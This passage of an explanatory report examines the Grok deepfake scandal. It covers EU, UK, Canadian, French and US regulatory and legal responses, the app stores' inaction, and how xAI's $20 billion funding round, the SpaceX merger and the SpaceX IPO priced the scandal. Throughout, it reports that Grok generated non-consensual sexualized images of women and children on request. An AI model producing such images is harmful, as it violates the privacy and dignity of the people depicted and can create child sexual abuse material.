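A company that breaches the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, which records its actions against very large platforms and search engines, shows no further step in the Grok case up to November 6. The list includes an action plan from X that the Commission accepted in July, but the plan probably belongs to an earlier case about X's blue checkmarks, in which the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome on December 3.

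The Grok case is moving slowly, but its pace is normal for the DSA. The Commission took about seven months to issue preliminary findings in its earlier case against X, nine for the shopping site Temu, ten for Pornhub and 15 for AliExpress. The Grok case was just over ten months old at the start of December. The Commission issued fines 19 months after opening the Temu case, almost two years after opening the X case and 28 months after opening the AliExpress case. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028.

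The Commission can act faster by imposing interim measures. On April 22, 2024, it told TikTok that it intended to impose them over TikTok Lite, a version of the app, and within two days TikTok had suspended the functions in question. The Commission's list includes no such warning to X. By January 26, 2026, X had announced its own restrictions, which weakened the case for an emergency order, although Reuters' tests on the following two days suggested that the emergency continued.

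In May, EU lawmakers and member states also agreed to amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to ban systems that generate sexualized deepfakes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the decision to the outrage over Grok. The ban applies from December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) noted that it also prohibits putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The ban can therefore cover general chatbots as well as apps made to undress people.

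The EU ban may still miss many of the pictures that Grok made in January. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the ban on images of adults covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A photo of a colleague edited with AI to add a bikini shows neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. Canadian lawmakers faced the same difficulty in the spring, when they amended a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to cover sexualized or humiliating contexts such as transparent swimwear.

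Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it hadn't yet enforced the DSA. That is a fair criticism of the delay, but the ban also covers small undressing apps with no social network, whereas the DSA applies to Grok because it is part of a very large platform.

### Data protection authorities and the Paris prosecutors

Digitally undressing someone in a photograph also involves processing their personal data. Data protection law applies whether or not the result counts as an intimate image, and it covers the separate Grok app, which Ofcom could not reach. On February 3, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into how X and xAI developed and released Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU because X has its European base there, opened its own investigation later that month. The Irish regulator is examining whether X had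 a lawful basis for using people's data, built data protection into the tool and assessed the risks beforehand. No decision from either authority had been reported by early December.

Canada's privacy commissioner, the only authority in this account to complete its work, found on June 11 that Grok's image tool had violated federal privacy law. X and xAI declined to suspend the tool. The commissioner could not fine them or force them to comply, and would have to take the matter to the Federal Court.

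The maximum fines elsewhere are much more serious:

| Law | Subject | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content on X | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks of building Grok into X | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Use of people's data | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
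| UK data protection law | Use of people's data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU AI Act | Banned image tools, from December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies. Under both data protection laws, the maximum is halved for failing to build in data protection or assess risks. The percentages in the table equal $40 million to $100 million for every $1 billion of revenue, so the maximum fine depends heavily on whether a regulator counts only X's revenue or that of the whole SpaceX group, which has owned X since February. Actual fines can be far below the maximum.

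French prosecutors can bring cases against individuals as well as companies. On January 2, French ministers reported Grok's output to them, calling it "manifestly illegal". Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent data extraction, and they expanded the investigation to include the deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On February 3, they searched X's Paris offices with the help of Europol, the EU's police agency.

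The prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on April 20. The allegations include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. Musk did not appear. The prosecutors said they could continue without him, but they have little power over him if he stays out of France. Vergnolle also points to a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. That suspicion is unproven, but if it is correct, the scandal was part of the effort to raise money and did not just coincide with it.

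Irish police were investigating 200 reports of Grok-generated images by mid-January and 244 by March 3, about half of them involving suspected child sexual abuse material. The people who requested the images could be prosecuted as a result.

### What American law could reach

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, was only partly in force in January 2026. The act immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-made one. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, but platforms had a year to prepare, so this duty did not begin until May 19, 2026. X therefore had no duty under this law to remove images that victims reported in January.

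Even the part of the Take It Down Act in force at the time did not clearly cover many of the Grok images. The Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity, sexually explicit conduct or certain sexual depictions of bodily fluids, and a picture of someone in a bikini usually has none of these. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such an image, but not to create one. When @Grok posts a picture automatically because a user asked, prosecutors would have to show who "knowingly" published it. They could use the separate federal laws on child sexual abuse material for some of the images of minors. The Take It Down Act gives victims no right to sue, and it leaves enforcement of the 48-hour rule to the Federal Trade Commission.

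State officials acted faster. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 into whether xAI had broken state law, and described the reports as an "avalanche". The investigation was still in progress in April, according to Reuters. On January 23, 35 state attorneys general sent a joint letter calling on xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes. The letter had no legal force, but it served as a warning because each signatory can sue under state law. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies ten months later.

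Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15 after Grok users made sexualized images from photographs of her, including one taken when she was a child. A proposed class action followed later that month. On March 16, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California because a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge. They want damages and an immediate order barring Grok from producing such material. The city of Baltimore sued on March 25 under consumer protection law, and in Britain the Labour MP Jess Asato sued on June 3 for misuse of private information.

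The American cases may depend on who created the pictures. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is much less clear that it protects a company whose own software makes the picture. Some plaintiffs therefore treat Grok as a defective product and argue that the harm occurs as soon as it generates the image, whatever happens to it afterwards. xAI could reply, as it did in Canada, that users are responsible. The Canadian commissioner rejected that argument, but the decision doesn't bind American judges.

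Vergnolle cites claims that go further, accusing xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of failing to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". Reuters' comparison of Grok with rival chatbots gives the second claim some support. The first would be much more serious if true, and the plaintiffs still have to prove it. There were no reports of a judgment in any of these cases by early December. Lawsuits can still force a company to hand over internal documents, which may eventually reveal more about what xAI's managers knew than regulators have published so far.

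### Apple and Google

Apple and Google could have stopped new downloads of Grok within hours, without a court order. Both companies' app store rules prohibit the kind of material Grok was producing. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Ed Markey, wrote to the two chief executives asking them to remove the X and Grok apps for breaking those rules. On January 15, a coalition of campaigners called Get Grok Gone delivered letters with the same demand, accusing both companies of profiting from the images.

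Neither Apple nor Google removed the X or Grok apps, and downloads of Grok rose that month. Removal would not have fully solved the problem, since people could still have used Grok on the web and existing users would have kept the app. Removing X would also have affected many people who had never used Grok. But the companies could have removed only the separate Grok app, or set a deadline for fixing it.

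On the day the EU's new ban took effect, the European Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep apps that generate non-consensual sexualized images from spreading on their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

### How fast each lever worked

The table counts days from December 31, 2025, when press reports about the December trend began to appear.

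| Lever | Days to action | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 (ministers' report), 34 (search) | Investigation open when Musk missed his hearing in April |
| Ofcom | 5 (first contact), 12 (investigation) | Narrowed in October; no finding by then |
| European Commission | 8 (order to keep records), 26 (investigation) | Undecided |
| National blocks | 10 to 16 | Lifted after 5 to 22 days |
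| California's attorney general | 14 | No reported outcome |
| Private and city lawsuits | 15 (St. Clair) to 154 (Asato) | No reported judgment |
| Campaigners' letters to app stores | 15 | Apps stayed |
| Letter from 35 attorneys general | 23 | No legal force |
| British and Irish data protection authorities | 34 and 48 | No reported decision |
| Canadian privacy commissioner | 162 (finding) | Violation found; companies refused to suspend the tool |
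| EU ban on undressing tools | 336 | In force since December 2 |

None of these authorities is known to have fined X or xAI over the images. When xAI announced its funding, and when Hegseth spoke six days later, no authority had yet found that anyone had broken the law. Canada did not issue its findings until June, and the Commission may not issue its own until 2028. But the images were public, so investors and Pentagon officials could see what Grok was doing without waiting for an official finding.

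### The censorship objection

Musk responded that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship", and on January 10 he called it "fascist". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, called for sanctions against the United Kingdom if it banned X. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) noted that the Commission risked another wave of criticism from the White House by opening its case.

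There is a serious argument against blocking X. Blocking the whole network to stop one of its functions would silence millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and a government that dislikes the network's politics could use the images as a pretext. Ofcom accepts part of this argument. It calls blocking a significant intervention that it is unlikely to make routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression. A rule against "sexualized" images could also catch satire, such as a cartoonish picture of a politician in a swimsuit, because the word is loose.

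The objection is much weaker against what the British and European regulators did. Ofcom judges whether platforms' systems protect people in the UK from content that is illegal there, and platforms may still show that content in other countries. It said it is "not a censor" and doesn't tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. Grok's pictures were also not opinions a government was trying to suppress. The 35 American attorneys general asked xAI for much the same thing as the foreign regulators, and Trump himself had signed a law against publishing non-consensual intimate images. The three national blocks are harder to defend on these grounds because they also cut off every lawful use of Grok, but they were brief and didn't affect the rest of X.

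American pressure on the EU extended to legal action in September, when the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to annul the €120 million fine in an EU court. The fine came from a different case, about checkmarks that could mislead users about who was behind an account. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that this was the department's second intervention on behalf of a Musk company in three months. A Commission spokesperson replied that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right" and that the Commission was ready to defend the fine in court.

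Whether such pressure has slowed the Grok case is uncertain. Vergnolle describes it as intense, and DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) considered geopolitics as a factor in the Commission's decisions before the scandal. Both DSA fines that the Commission's list records after X's fell on Chinese-owned shopping sites, as one would expect from a regulator wary of Washington, but those cases dated from 2024 and were further along. The Commission has also kept up its cases against American companies. On December 3, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, in a case opened in April 2024.

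## How the $20 billion round was put together

Investors had bought about two thirds of the shares in xAI's $20 billion round before any regulator stepped in over Grok's pictures. The timing became clear only months later, when SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, published its accounts before selling shares to the public. On January 6, outsiders knew little beyond the total and some of the investors' names.

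### The steps of a late-stage round

A private company raising money on this scale first sets a target and a price, then presents the terms to investors. Interested investors examine the company's accounts and request an allocation, the amount they will be allowed to invest. They commit by signing a purchase agreement, then pay and receive their shares at the closing. A large round can have several closings, weeks apart but at the same price. The company usually announces the round after these steps are complete.

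Bad news has less effect on a funding round the later it arrives. Before signing, an investor can walk away. Between signing and closing, the agreement typically lets the investor withdraw only if the company has misstated something important or suffered serious damage. After closing, the company has the money, and an unhappy investor can do little except complain or look for a buyer for its shares.

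A valuation can also be "pre-money," the company's value before the new investment, or "post-money," which includes that investment. Investors who put $20 billion into a company valued at $230 billion get 8.0% of it if the valuation is pre-money, because the total is then $250 billion, and 8.7% if it is post-money.

### What xAI announced and what it left out

xAI named six financial investors: Valor Equity Partners, StepStone Group, Fidelity, Baron Capital Group, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor. It also named two strategic investors, meaning investors that do business with the company. These were Nvidia, which makes the chips xAI uses, and Cisco, which makes networking equipment. The target had been $15 billion. Srivastava's report for Reuters, *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round* (2026), noted that demand for AI deals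 had stayed strong despite warnings of a bubble. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies."

In the announcement, xAI listed Grok Imagine among its achievements of 2025 and praised the tool's editing abilities. At the time, people on X were using Grok to remove clothes from images of strangers. xAI said it would spend the money on infrastructure, products and research, and did not mention safety.

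xAI did not say how much each investor had put in or how the total was split between equity and debt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). Nor did it give a valuation, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Raises $20B In Series E Funding Round* noted, although CNBC had reported about $230 billion.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, is the best source for the missing details. It shows that xAI had authorized 265.0 million Series E shares at $75.46 each, or $20.0 billion in total, so the round was all equity. Some of the uncertainty about debt probably came from a separate deal of about the same size. Sacra's *xAI*, a profile by a private-company research firm, describes a vehicle set up to buy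 Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, with $7.5 billion of equity and $12.5 billion of debt.

The $230 billion was almost certainly a pre-money valuation. CNBC described it that way in November, and the SpaceX merger terms also support this reading. In February, SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion and offered eligible staff $75.46 in cash per share, the same as the Series E price. Subtracting the $20 billion raised in the round from $250 billion leaves $230 billion.

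### What the investors got for their money

Series E investors bought preferred shares. If xAI had shut down or been sold at a low price, these investors could have claimed their $75.46 a share before holders of ordinary shares received anything. Such claims across all of xAI's preferred shares came to about $40 billion, so xAI could have lost more than four fifths of its $250 billion value and a sale would still have repaid every preferred investor. This made a scandal less threatening to them, but the protection would have ended if xAI had gone public and the preferred shares had become ordinary ones.

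Series E investors got very little control. Each of their shares had one vote, so the whole round came with 265 million votes. The 750 million Series A shares outstanding had ten votes each, or 7.5 billion in total. SpaceX states that Musk held a majority of the votes in xAI, so an investor who wanted a safer image tool would have had to persuade him. Investors may have negotiated private side agreements, but the published share rights cover only dividends, repayment, conversion and voting.

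### When the investors committed

Bloomberg reported on the day of the announcement that the investment had been in the works for months. The first sign came on September 19, when Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) described a round of more than $10 billion. Its investors included Valor and the Qatar Investment Authority, which were both on the January list too. SpaceX's accounts show only two series of xAI preferred shares first sold in 2025. The earlier one, Series D, brought in about $6.4 billion, too little to be the round Bloomberg described. If xAI did receive the money reported in September, it probably became part of the later one, Series E.

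In November, CNBC reported that xAI was raising $15 billion at a $200 billion valuation, and Musk called the report "false". But on November 18, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, told investors the terms of a $15 billion share sale at a $230 billion valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Republic World's *Musk’s xAI In Advanced Talks To Raise $15 Billion* (2025). A week later, CNBC reported that investors had an extra week, until December 19, to secure their allocations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk-Backed xAI's $15 Billion Series E Deadline Reportedly Extended* (2025).

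The price had thus been proposed more than a month before undressing people with Grok became a trend on X, and the deadline passed several days before the trend began. By December 31, xAI had issued 179.2 million Series E shares, worth $13.5 billion. The buyers could have known about "MechaHitler" and the earlier reports of Grok undressing women, but not about what happened in January. The scandal cannot have influenced their decision to invest, so their investment doesn't show that they considered it unimportant.

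The remaining $6.5 billion is harder to date. xAI said on January 6 that the round was complete, but Tesla did not sign its agreement until January 16. Either xAI was counting money that Tesla hadn't formally promised, or Tesla's $2 billion came on top of the $20 billion.

HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, disclosed a $3 billion investment on February 18. It said only that it had invested before SpaceX acquired xAI in early February, while Business Recorder's *Saudi’s Humain invested $3 billion in xAI’s Series E funding round* (2026) placed the investment "just prior" to the acquisition. xAI had not named HUMAIN on January 6, although $3 billion is the largest individual investment disclosed so far. HUMAIN may have joined late, or it may have committed in December and preferred to stay unnamed.

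If Tesla and HUMAIN were both part of the original $20 billion and paid in 2026, they account for $5 billion of the remaining $6.5 billion. Most of the money that arrived after the scandal would have come from another Musk company and a business partner. Independent investors would have had at most about $1.5 billion left to pay, so the round offers little evidence of how they reacted to the scandal.

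### Tesla's $2 billion

In early November, Tesla's shareholders had voted on a nonbinding proposal asking the board to authorize an investment in xAI. It received 1.06 billion votes in favor and 916.3 million against, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025). But holders of more than 473 million shares abstained, more than twice as many as on any other proposal that year. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with about 43% support. It would have had about 54% if abstentions were not counted.

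Tesla's board had made no recommendation because Musk runs both companies. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, said the board had not previously looked at xAI's finances or done the checks an investment would require, according to Sherwood News' *Tesla shareholders support Musk much more than Musk’s xAI*. Any such checks must therefore have taken place mostly between November and mid-January. Their last two weeks would have coincided with the scandal, and Tesla signed two days after California opened its investigation. Unlike most other investors, the board had a chance to consider the images before signing.

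When Tesla disclosed the deal on January 28, Musk told analysts, "We're just doing what shareholders asked us to do, pretty much." That is a generous reading of the vote, because the measure had failed under Tesla's rules even though more shareholders supported the idea than opposed it. The board was free to ignore the result. Mathews (2026) reported in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI* that executives justified the deal by saying Tesla would need to spend less on its own AI, its cars already used Grok, and xAI could eventually help manage fleets of self-driving cars and robots. Electrek reported that Tesla and xAI also signed a framework agreement for evaluating joint AI projects.

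Tesla said it bought on the same terms as earlier investors, and the price it paid can be checked. The deal needed regulatory approval, and by the time the waiting period ended, SpaceX owned xAI. SpaceX therefore issued its own shares to Tesla on March 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026). After a later stock split, Tesla had 18,990,195 SpaceX shares. Reversing the split and the merger's exchange rate gives about 26.5 million xAI shares, or $75.46 each. Tesla paid the full pre-scandal price even though investigations had since begun.

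An independent buyer might have asked for a discount or waited a few weeks to see whether the regulators acted. But companies seldom change the price for the last investors in a round, because those who have already paid would object. The stronger criticism is that Tesla's board agreed at that moment to invest in a company controlled by Tesla's own chief executive, whatever the price.

### Investors that also do business with xAI

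Several of the investors had a second financial relationship with xAI. In the simplest case, Nvidia invests in xAI, which buys Nvidia's chips directly or through a leasing vehicle, so part of Nvidia's money returns to it as sales. Critics call this circular financing. The usual worry is that it makes demand look stronger than it is, since the seller is helping to pay for its own product. It also concentrates risk, because if xAI failed, Nvidia would lose both its investment and a large customer.

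Nobody has disclosed how much Nvidia put into the Series E. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion, but Sacra assigns that sum to the chip-leasing vehicle. Even $2 billion would have paid for less than a sixth of what the AI business spent on data centers and equipment in 2025, so xAI's demand for chips did not depend on Nvidia's money. Suppliers in many industries lend to or invest in their customers, which is reasonable if the customer has a real use for the product.

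Valor was both a shareholder in xAI and a lessor of its chips. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, also sits on SpaceX's board. An xAI subsidiary agreed to three leases of computing equipment from Valor, with payments totaling $20.2 billion, and Valor collected $885 million in lease payments in 2025. These leases probably correspond to the chip-leasing vehicle that Sacra describes. In one transaction in November 2025, the xAI subsidiary sold equipment and leased it back. SpaceX accounts for this as a loan and records about $4.5 billion of debt.

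HUMAIN is a customer as well as an investor. According to Sacra, xAI is building data centers with the company in Saudi Arabia and deploying Grok across the country's public and private sectors.

Money also moves between Musk's companies. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, and xAI bought $506 million of Tesla's large batteries in 2025 to support its data centers. xAI spent another $303 million on purchases from Tesla in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX had also bought shares in xAI before taking it over. SpaceX's accounts imply that it held about 55 million Series D shares, worth about $2 billion at the issue price.

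These ties gave some investors reasons to support xAI that had nothing to do with Grok's behavior. Nvidia earns money when xAI builds a data center, and Valor needs xAI to keep paying rent. But xAI mentioned no comparable business with Fidelity, StepStone or Baron, so circular financing cannot explain the whole round. These three investors presumably expected xAI to become more valuable.

### How long $20 billion would last

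xAI needed the money because its spending was several times its revenue. SpaceX reports X and xAI together as its "AI segment". The capital spending figure for 2025 comes from an analysis of the S-1 by the investor Tunguz (2026). The one for 2026 is an estimate.

| AI segment | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Operating loss | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
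| Loss before depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | about $6 billion |

xAI's operating loss and capital spending for 2025 add up to $19.1 billion, so at that rate the round would have covered about a year. But this total counts some of the chips twice. Capital spending includes a chip's full price when xAI buys it, and the operating loss includes the same price again as depreciation, spread over five or six years. Depreciation makes up a large part of the operating loss.

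SpaceX reports cash flow only for the whole company, but the AI segment's loss before depreciation is a fair substitute for its cash losses. That loss plus capital spending comes to $13.9 billion. SpaceX also paid about $1.5 billion in interest, nearly all of it on debts from X and xAI. At that total of $15.4 billion a year, $20 billion would have lasted almost 16 months.

SpaceX's total capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was almost $6 billion higher than a year earlier, which puts it at roughly $10 billion. If the AI segment accounted for 61% of that, as in 2025, it spent about $6 billion in three months. At that rate, with losses and interest included, the $20 billion would have lasted about eight months, or closer to six if AI's share had grown.

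xAI could also borrow, and in 2025 the AI segment took in about $16 billion from loans and similar arrangements, some of which replaced older debt. The borrowing was expensive. Notes that xAI issued in June 2025 paid 12.5% a year, which suggests that lenders saw a considerable risk of not getting their money back. Selling shares at a high price was much more attractive, and xAI would soon have had to do it again.

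Even at this rate of spending, xAI could have afforded more safety work. Employing a hundred more people at $1 million a year each would have cost $100 million a year, or 0.5% of the round. Its safety team was small in 2025 because of the company's choices about priorities and speed.

The image tool can't have brought in much of the money for all this. Most of the segment's revenue comes from X's advertising and subscriptions, and Sacra estimates that xAI without X's advertising was earning about $500 million a year at the end of 2025. The number of people paying for Grok's own plans rose from about 0.9 million to 1.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, while xAI was putting image generation behind paywalls, but the later figure includes a new "Lite" plan, and people subscribe for many reasons. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions was $177 million higher than a year earlier, while advertising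 revenue was $100 million lower, which SpaceX attributes to a rebuild of its advertising system. Even if all the subscription growth had come from the images, it would have covered little more than two days of the segment's combined losses, interest, and spending on data centers and equipment. User growth helped xAI more by giving investors a reason to believe in a $230 billion valuation, about 70 times the segment's 2025 revenue.

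## How investors priced the scandal

xAI's price never visibly fell. Investors valued the company at about $230 billion in the January round, and SpaceX valued it at $250 billion when it took xAI over on February 2. In June, SpaceX sold shares to the public at a price that made the whole group worth about $1.77 trillion. The scandal may still have cost xAI something, since a price that holds steady might otherwise have risen. And hardly any independent buyer had to put a price on xAI alone after the images appeared.

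A share price also reflects only what a scandal will cost shareholders. The harm to the women and children in the pictures affects the price only if courts, regulators, customers or advertisers cost the company money.

### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX arrived at the $250 billion by adding the cash from the round to the price xAI had proposed to investors in November, without reassessing what xAI was worth. Regulators in several countries were by then investigating Grok, and a buyer with no connection to xAI would probably have asked for a discount.

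Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX's accounts treat the merger as a deal between "entities under common control". xAI's owners received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, except for some employees who took cash. The price in such an exchange mainly determines how the two groups of owners divide the combined company. If SpaceX overpaid, its other shareholders lost out, but Musk had a large stake in both companies and would have made up much of his loss on SpaceX through his gain on xAI.

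The merger could therefore have hidden a fall in xAI's value. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as burdened with billions of dollars of debt, short of revenue and under growing regulatory scrutiny over the sexualized images. If the scandal had reduced xAI's value by 10%, or $25 billion, SpaceX's existing shareholders would have absorbed part of the loss without any published price changing.

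### The public offering

The buyers in June were much more independent and knew about the images, but they could not buy xAI without also buying SpaceX's rocket business and Starlink, its satellite internet service. By Tunguz's figures, SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion consisted of $11.4 billion from Starlink, $4.1 billion from rocket launches and related work, and $3.2 billion from the AI segment. Only Starlink made an operating profit. Much of the price reflected hopes for businesses that barely exist yet. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reported that SpaceX put its potential market at $26.5 trillion.

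At its merger price, xAI made up about a seventh of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation, so a 10% cut in xAI's value would have lowered SpaceX's offer price of $135 a share by less than $2. SpaceX's shares have moved far more for other reasons. They reached a record $225 within days of the offering, according to *SpaceX left behind as US stocks rally* (Evans, 2026), and had lost half of that by August 5. On that day alone they fell from $125.33 to $108.27, according to The Primer Desk (2026), a little-known research site that works from SpaceX's filings. The one-day fall erased about $224 billion, nearly the whole value of xAI in the January round. It came after SpaceX's first quarterly results as a public company, and *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (Axios, 2026) reported that investors were waiting for progress in AI.

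A Series E share of xAI bought for $75.46 corresponded to about 0.72 SpaceX shares, based on the merger's exchange rate and SpaceX's five-for-one stock split in May.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of one former Series E share | Change from $75.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2, merger | $105 (implied) | $75.46 | none |
| June 12, public offering | $135 | $97 | +28% |
| June, record | $225 | $161 | +114% |
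| August 5 | $108 | $78 | +3% |
| Around December 1 | about $125 | about $90 | +19% |

These investors had a paper gain at every date in the table. But they made it as owners of a small part of SpaceX, and nobody can tell what an xAI share would have sold for on its own.

The lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon in November were the first big legal step over the images since SpaceX's shares began trading. *Musk's SpaceX Slapped With Lawsuits Over Explosion of Sick Images* (Thompson, 2026) reported that more states were investigating by then. On December 1, *SpaceX遭两州起诉 AI业务1.7万亿估值面临考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, said the suits put direct pressure on the AI business, but it put SpaceX's value at about $1.7 trillion and its shares close to the offer price. The 40 analysts it counted expected the shares to roughly double. So the shares had not collapsed, though a fall of a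 few percent would have been hard to notice. Investors also expected a large block of shares to become available for sale in December, which can push a price down by itself.

The cost of borrowing supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness as evidence. xAI paid 12.5% a year on the notes it issued in June 2025. In March 2026, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan to pay off the debts of xAI and X, and in June it replaced that loan with $25 billion of bonds at an average of about 5.9%, as The Primer Desk reported. That was less than half the rate on xAI's notes, but the lenders were relying on all of SpaceX, including Starlink's profits, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how they saw Grok.

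### The risks SpaceX disclosed

Anyone who bought shares in June could read about the images in SpaceX's S-1. SpaceX wrote that Grok offers modes for "less reserved or irreverent outputs", including "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice. It warned that these modes carry "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and could lead to lawsuits, fines, a backlash from advertisers or limits on where it can sell its products. The June 1 version, dated five months after the scandal, still describes both modes as current features.

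SpaceX also disclosed that regulators and law enforcement in the United States and abroad were investigating claims that people had used its AI to make nonconsensual explicit images and to show children in sexualized contexts. It cited the Irish data protection inquiry as an example and mentioned a separate American inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It added that Apple and Google could remove its apps and that fines are increasingly based on worldwide revenue.

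The warning about losing access to markets, which Reuters first reported in April, could matter most to SpaceX's value. Reuters noted that it was unclear whether a government might shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. The S-1 also says that in August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country because of a dispute with X, which SpaceX did not own at the time but does now. A government angry about Grok could similarly put pressure on Starlink, the only part of SpaceX that made an operating profit in 2025. Losing 5% of Starlink's 2025 revenue would cost $570 million a year.

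### The $530 million reserve

SpaceX had set aside a large sum for legal losses. Little or none of it is likely to be for the images, but some of the coverage connected the two. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*, for example, reported hundreds of millions of dollars in expected costs from cases involving xAI, Grok, copyright, privacy and deepfakes.

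Companies must record a loss from a legal case once they think it is probable and can estimate its size. SpaceX had recorded $530 million on this basis as of December 31, 2025. The earliest lawsuit it lists over Grok's images dates from January 23, 2026. Accounting rules allow a company to adjust its year-end figures for later information if the cause existed at year-end. A few late-December images could have qualified, but most were made in January. SpaceX also wrote that it would defend itself "vigorously" in these cases, which companies seldom write about a case they expect to lose.

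SpaceX didn't break down the $530 million by case, but two cases could account for more than half. In April 2025, a jury awarded $105 million against Twitter for infringing a video patent, and the judge later added $67 million in interest. The European Commission's €120 million fine over X's blue checkmarks and other failings was worth roughly $140 million. If SpaceX set aside the full amount for both while appealing, they make up about $312 million of the total. Music publishers and Dutch privacy groups were also suing.

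By the end of June, the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, listed the Grok deepfakes among the disputes SpaceX described alongside this figure. The suits over Grok had multiplied in those six months, so the reserve would more likely have grown if SpaceX had come to expect large losses from them. A payment or settlement in an older case may explain the drop.

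The images had cost SpaceX almost nothing, as measured by its reserve for what it expected to pay. The risk could still be large, because SpaceX wrote that it could not estimate possible losses in its other cases, and accounting rules don't allow a reserve for a loss that is merely possible.

### What the fines could cost

An investor can calculate the maximum fines in the two best-known investigations, by Ofcom and the European Commission. The table shows these maximums based on 2025 revenue, first for the AI segment alone and then for all of SpaceX.

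| | AI segment, $3.2 billion | All of SpaceX, $18.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| UK maximum, 10% | $320 million | $1.87 billion |
| EU maximum, 6% | $192 million | $1.12 billion |
| Both | $512 million | $2.99 billion |
| Share of the $20 billion raised | 2.6% | 15% |

Either total looks small beside the value of the business. The lower is 0.2% of xAI's $230 billion valuation, and the higher is 0.2% of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation. SpaceX paid $1.16 billion in penalties for repaying the debts of xAI and X early, more than twice the lower total.

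An investor would also allow for the chance of a modest fine or none at all. As an illustration, if each regulator had an even chance of imposing a fine of a quarter of the maximum, the expected cost would be an eighth of the combined maximum, or $64 million based on the AI segment's revenue and $374 million based on SpaceX's. The Commission's earlier fine against X equaled almost three quarters of a 6% fine on the AI segment's 2025 revenue, so assuming a quarter of the maximum may be too optimistic for the smaller base. But even if a fine at the full rate had been certain, it would not have threatened the company.

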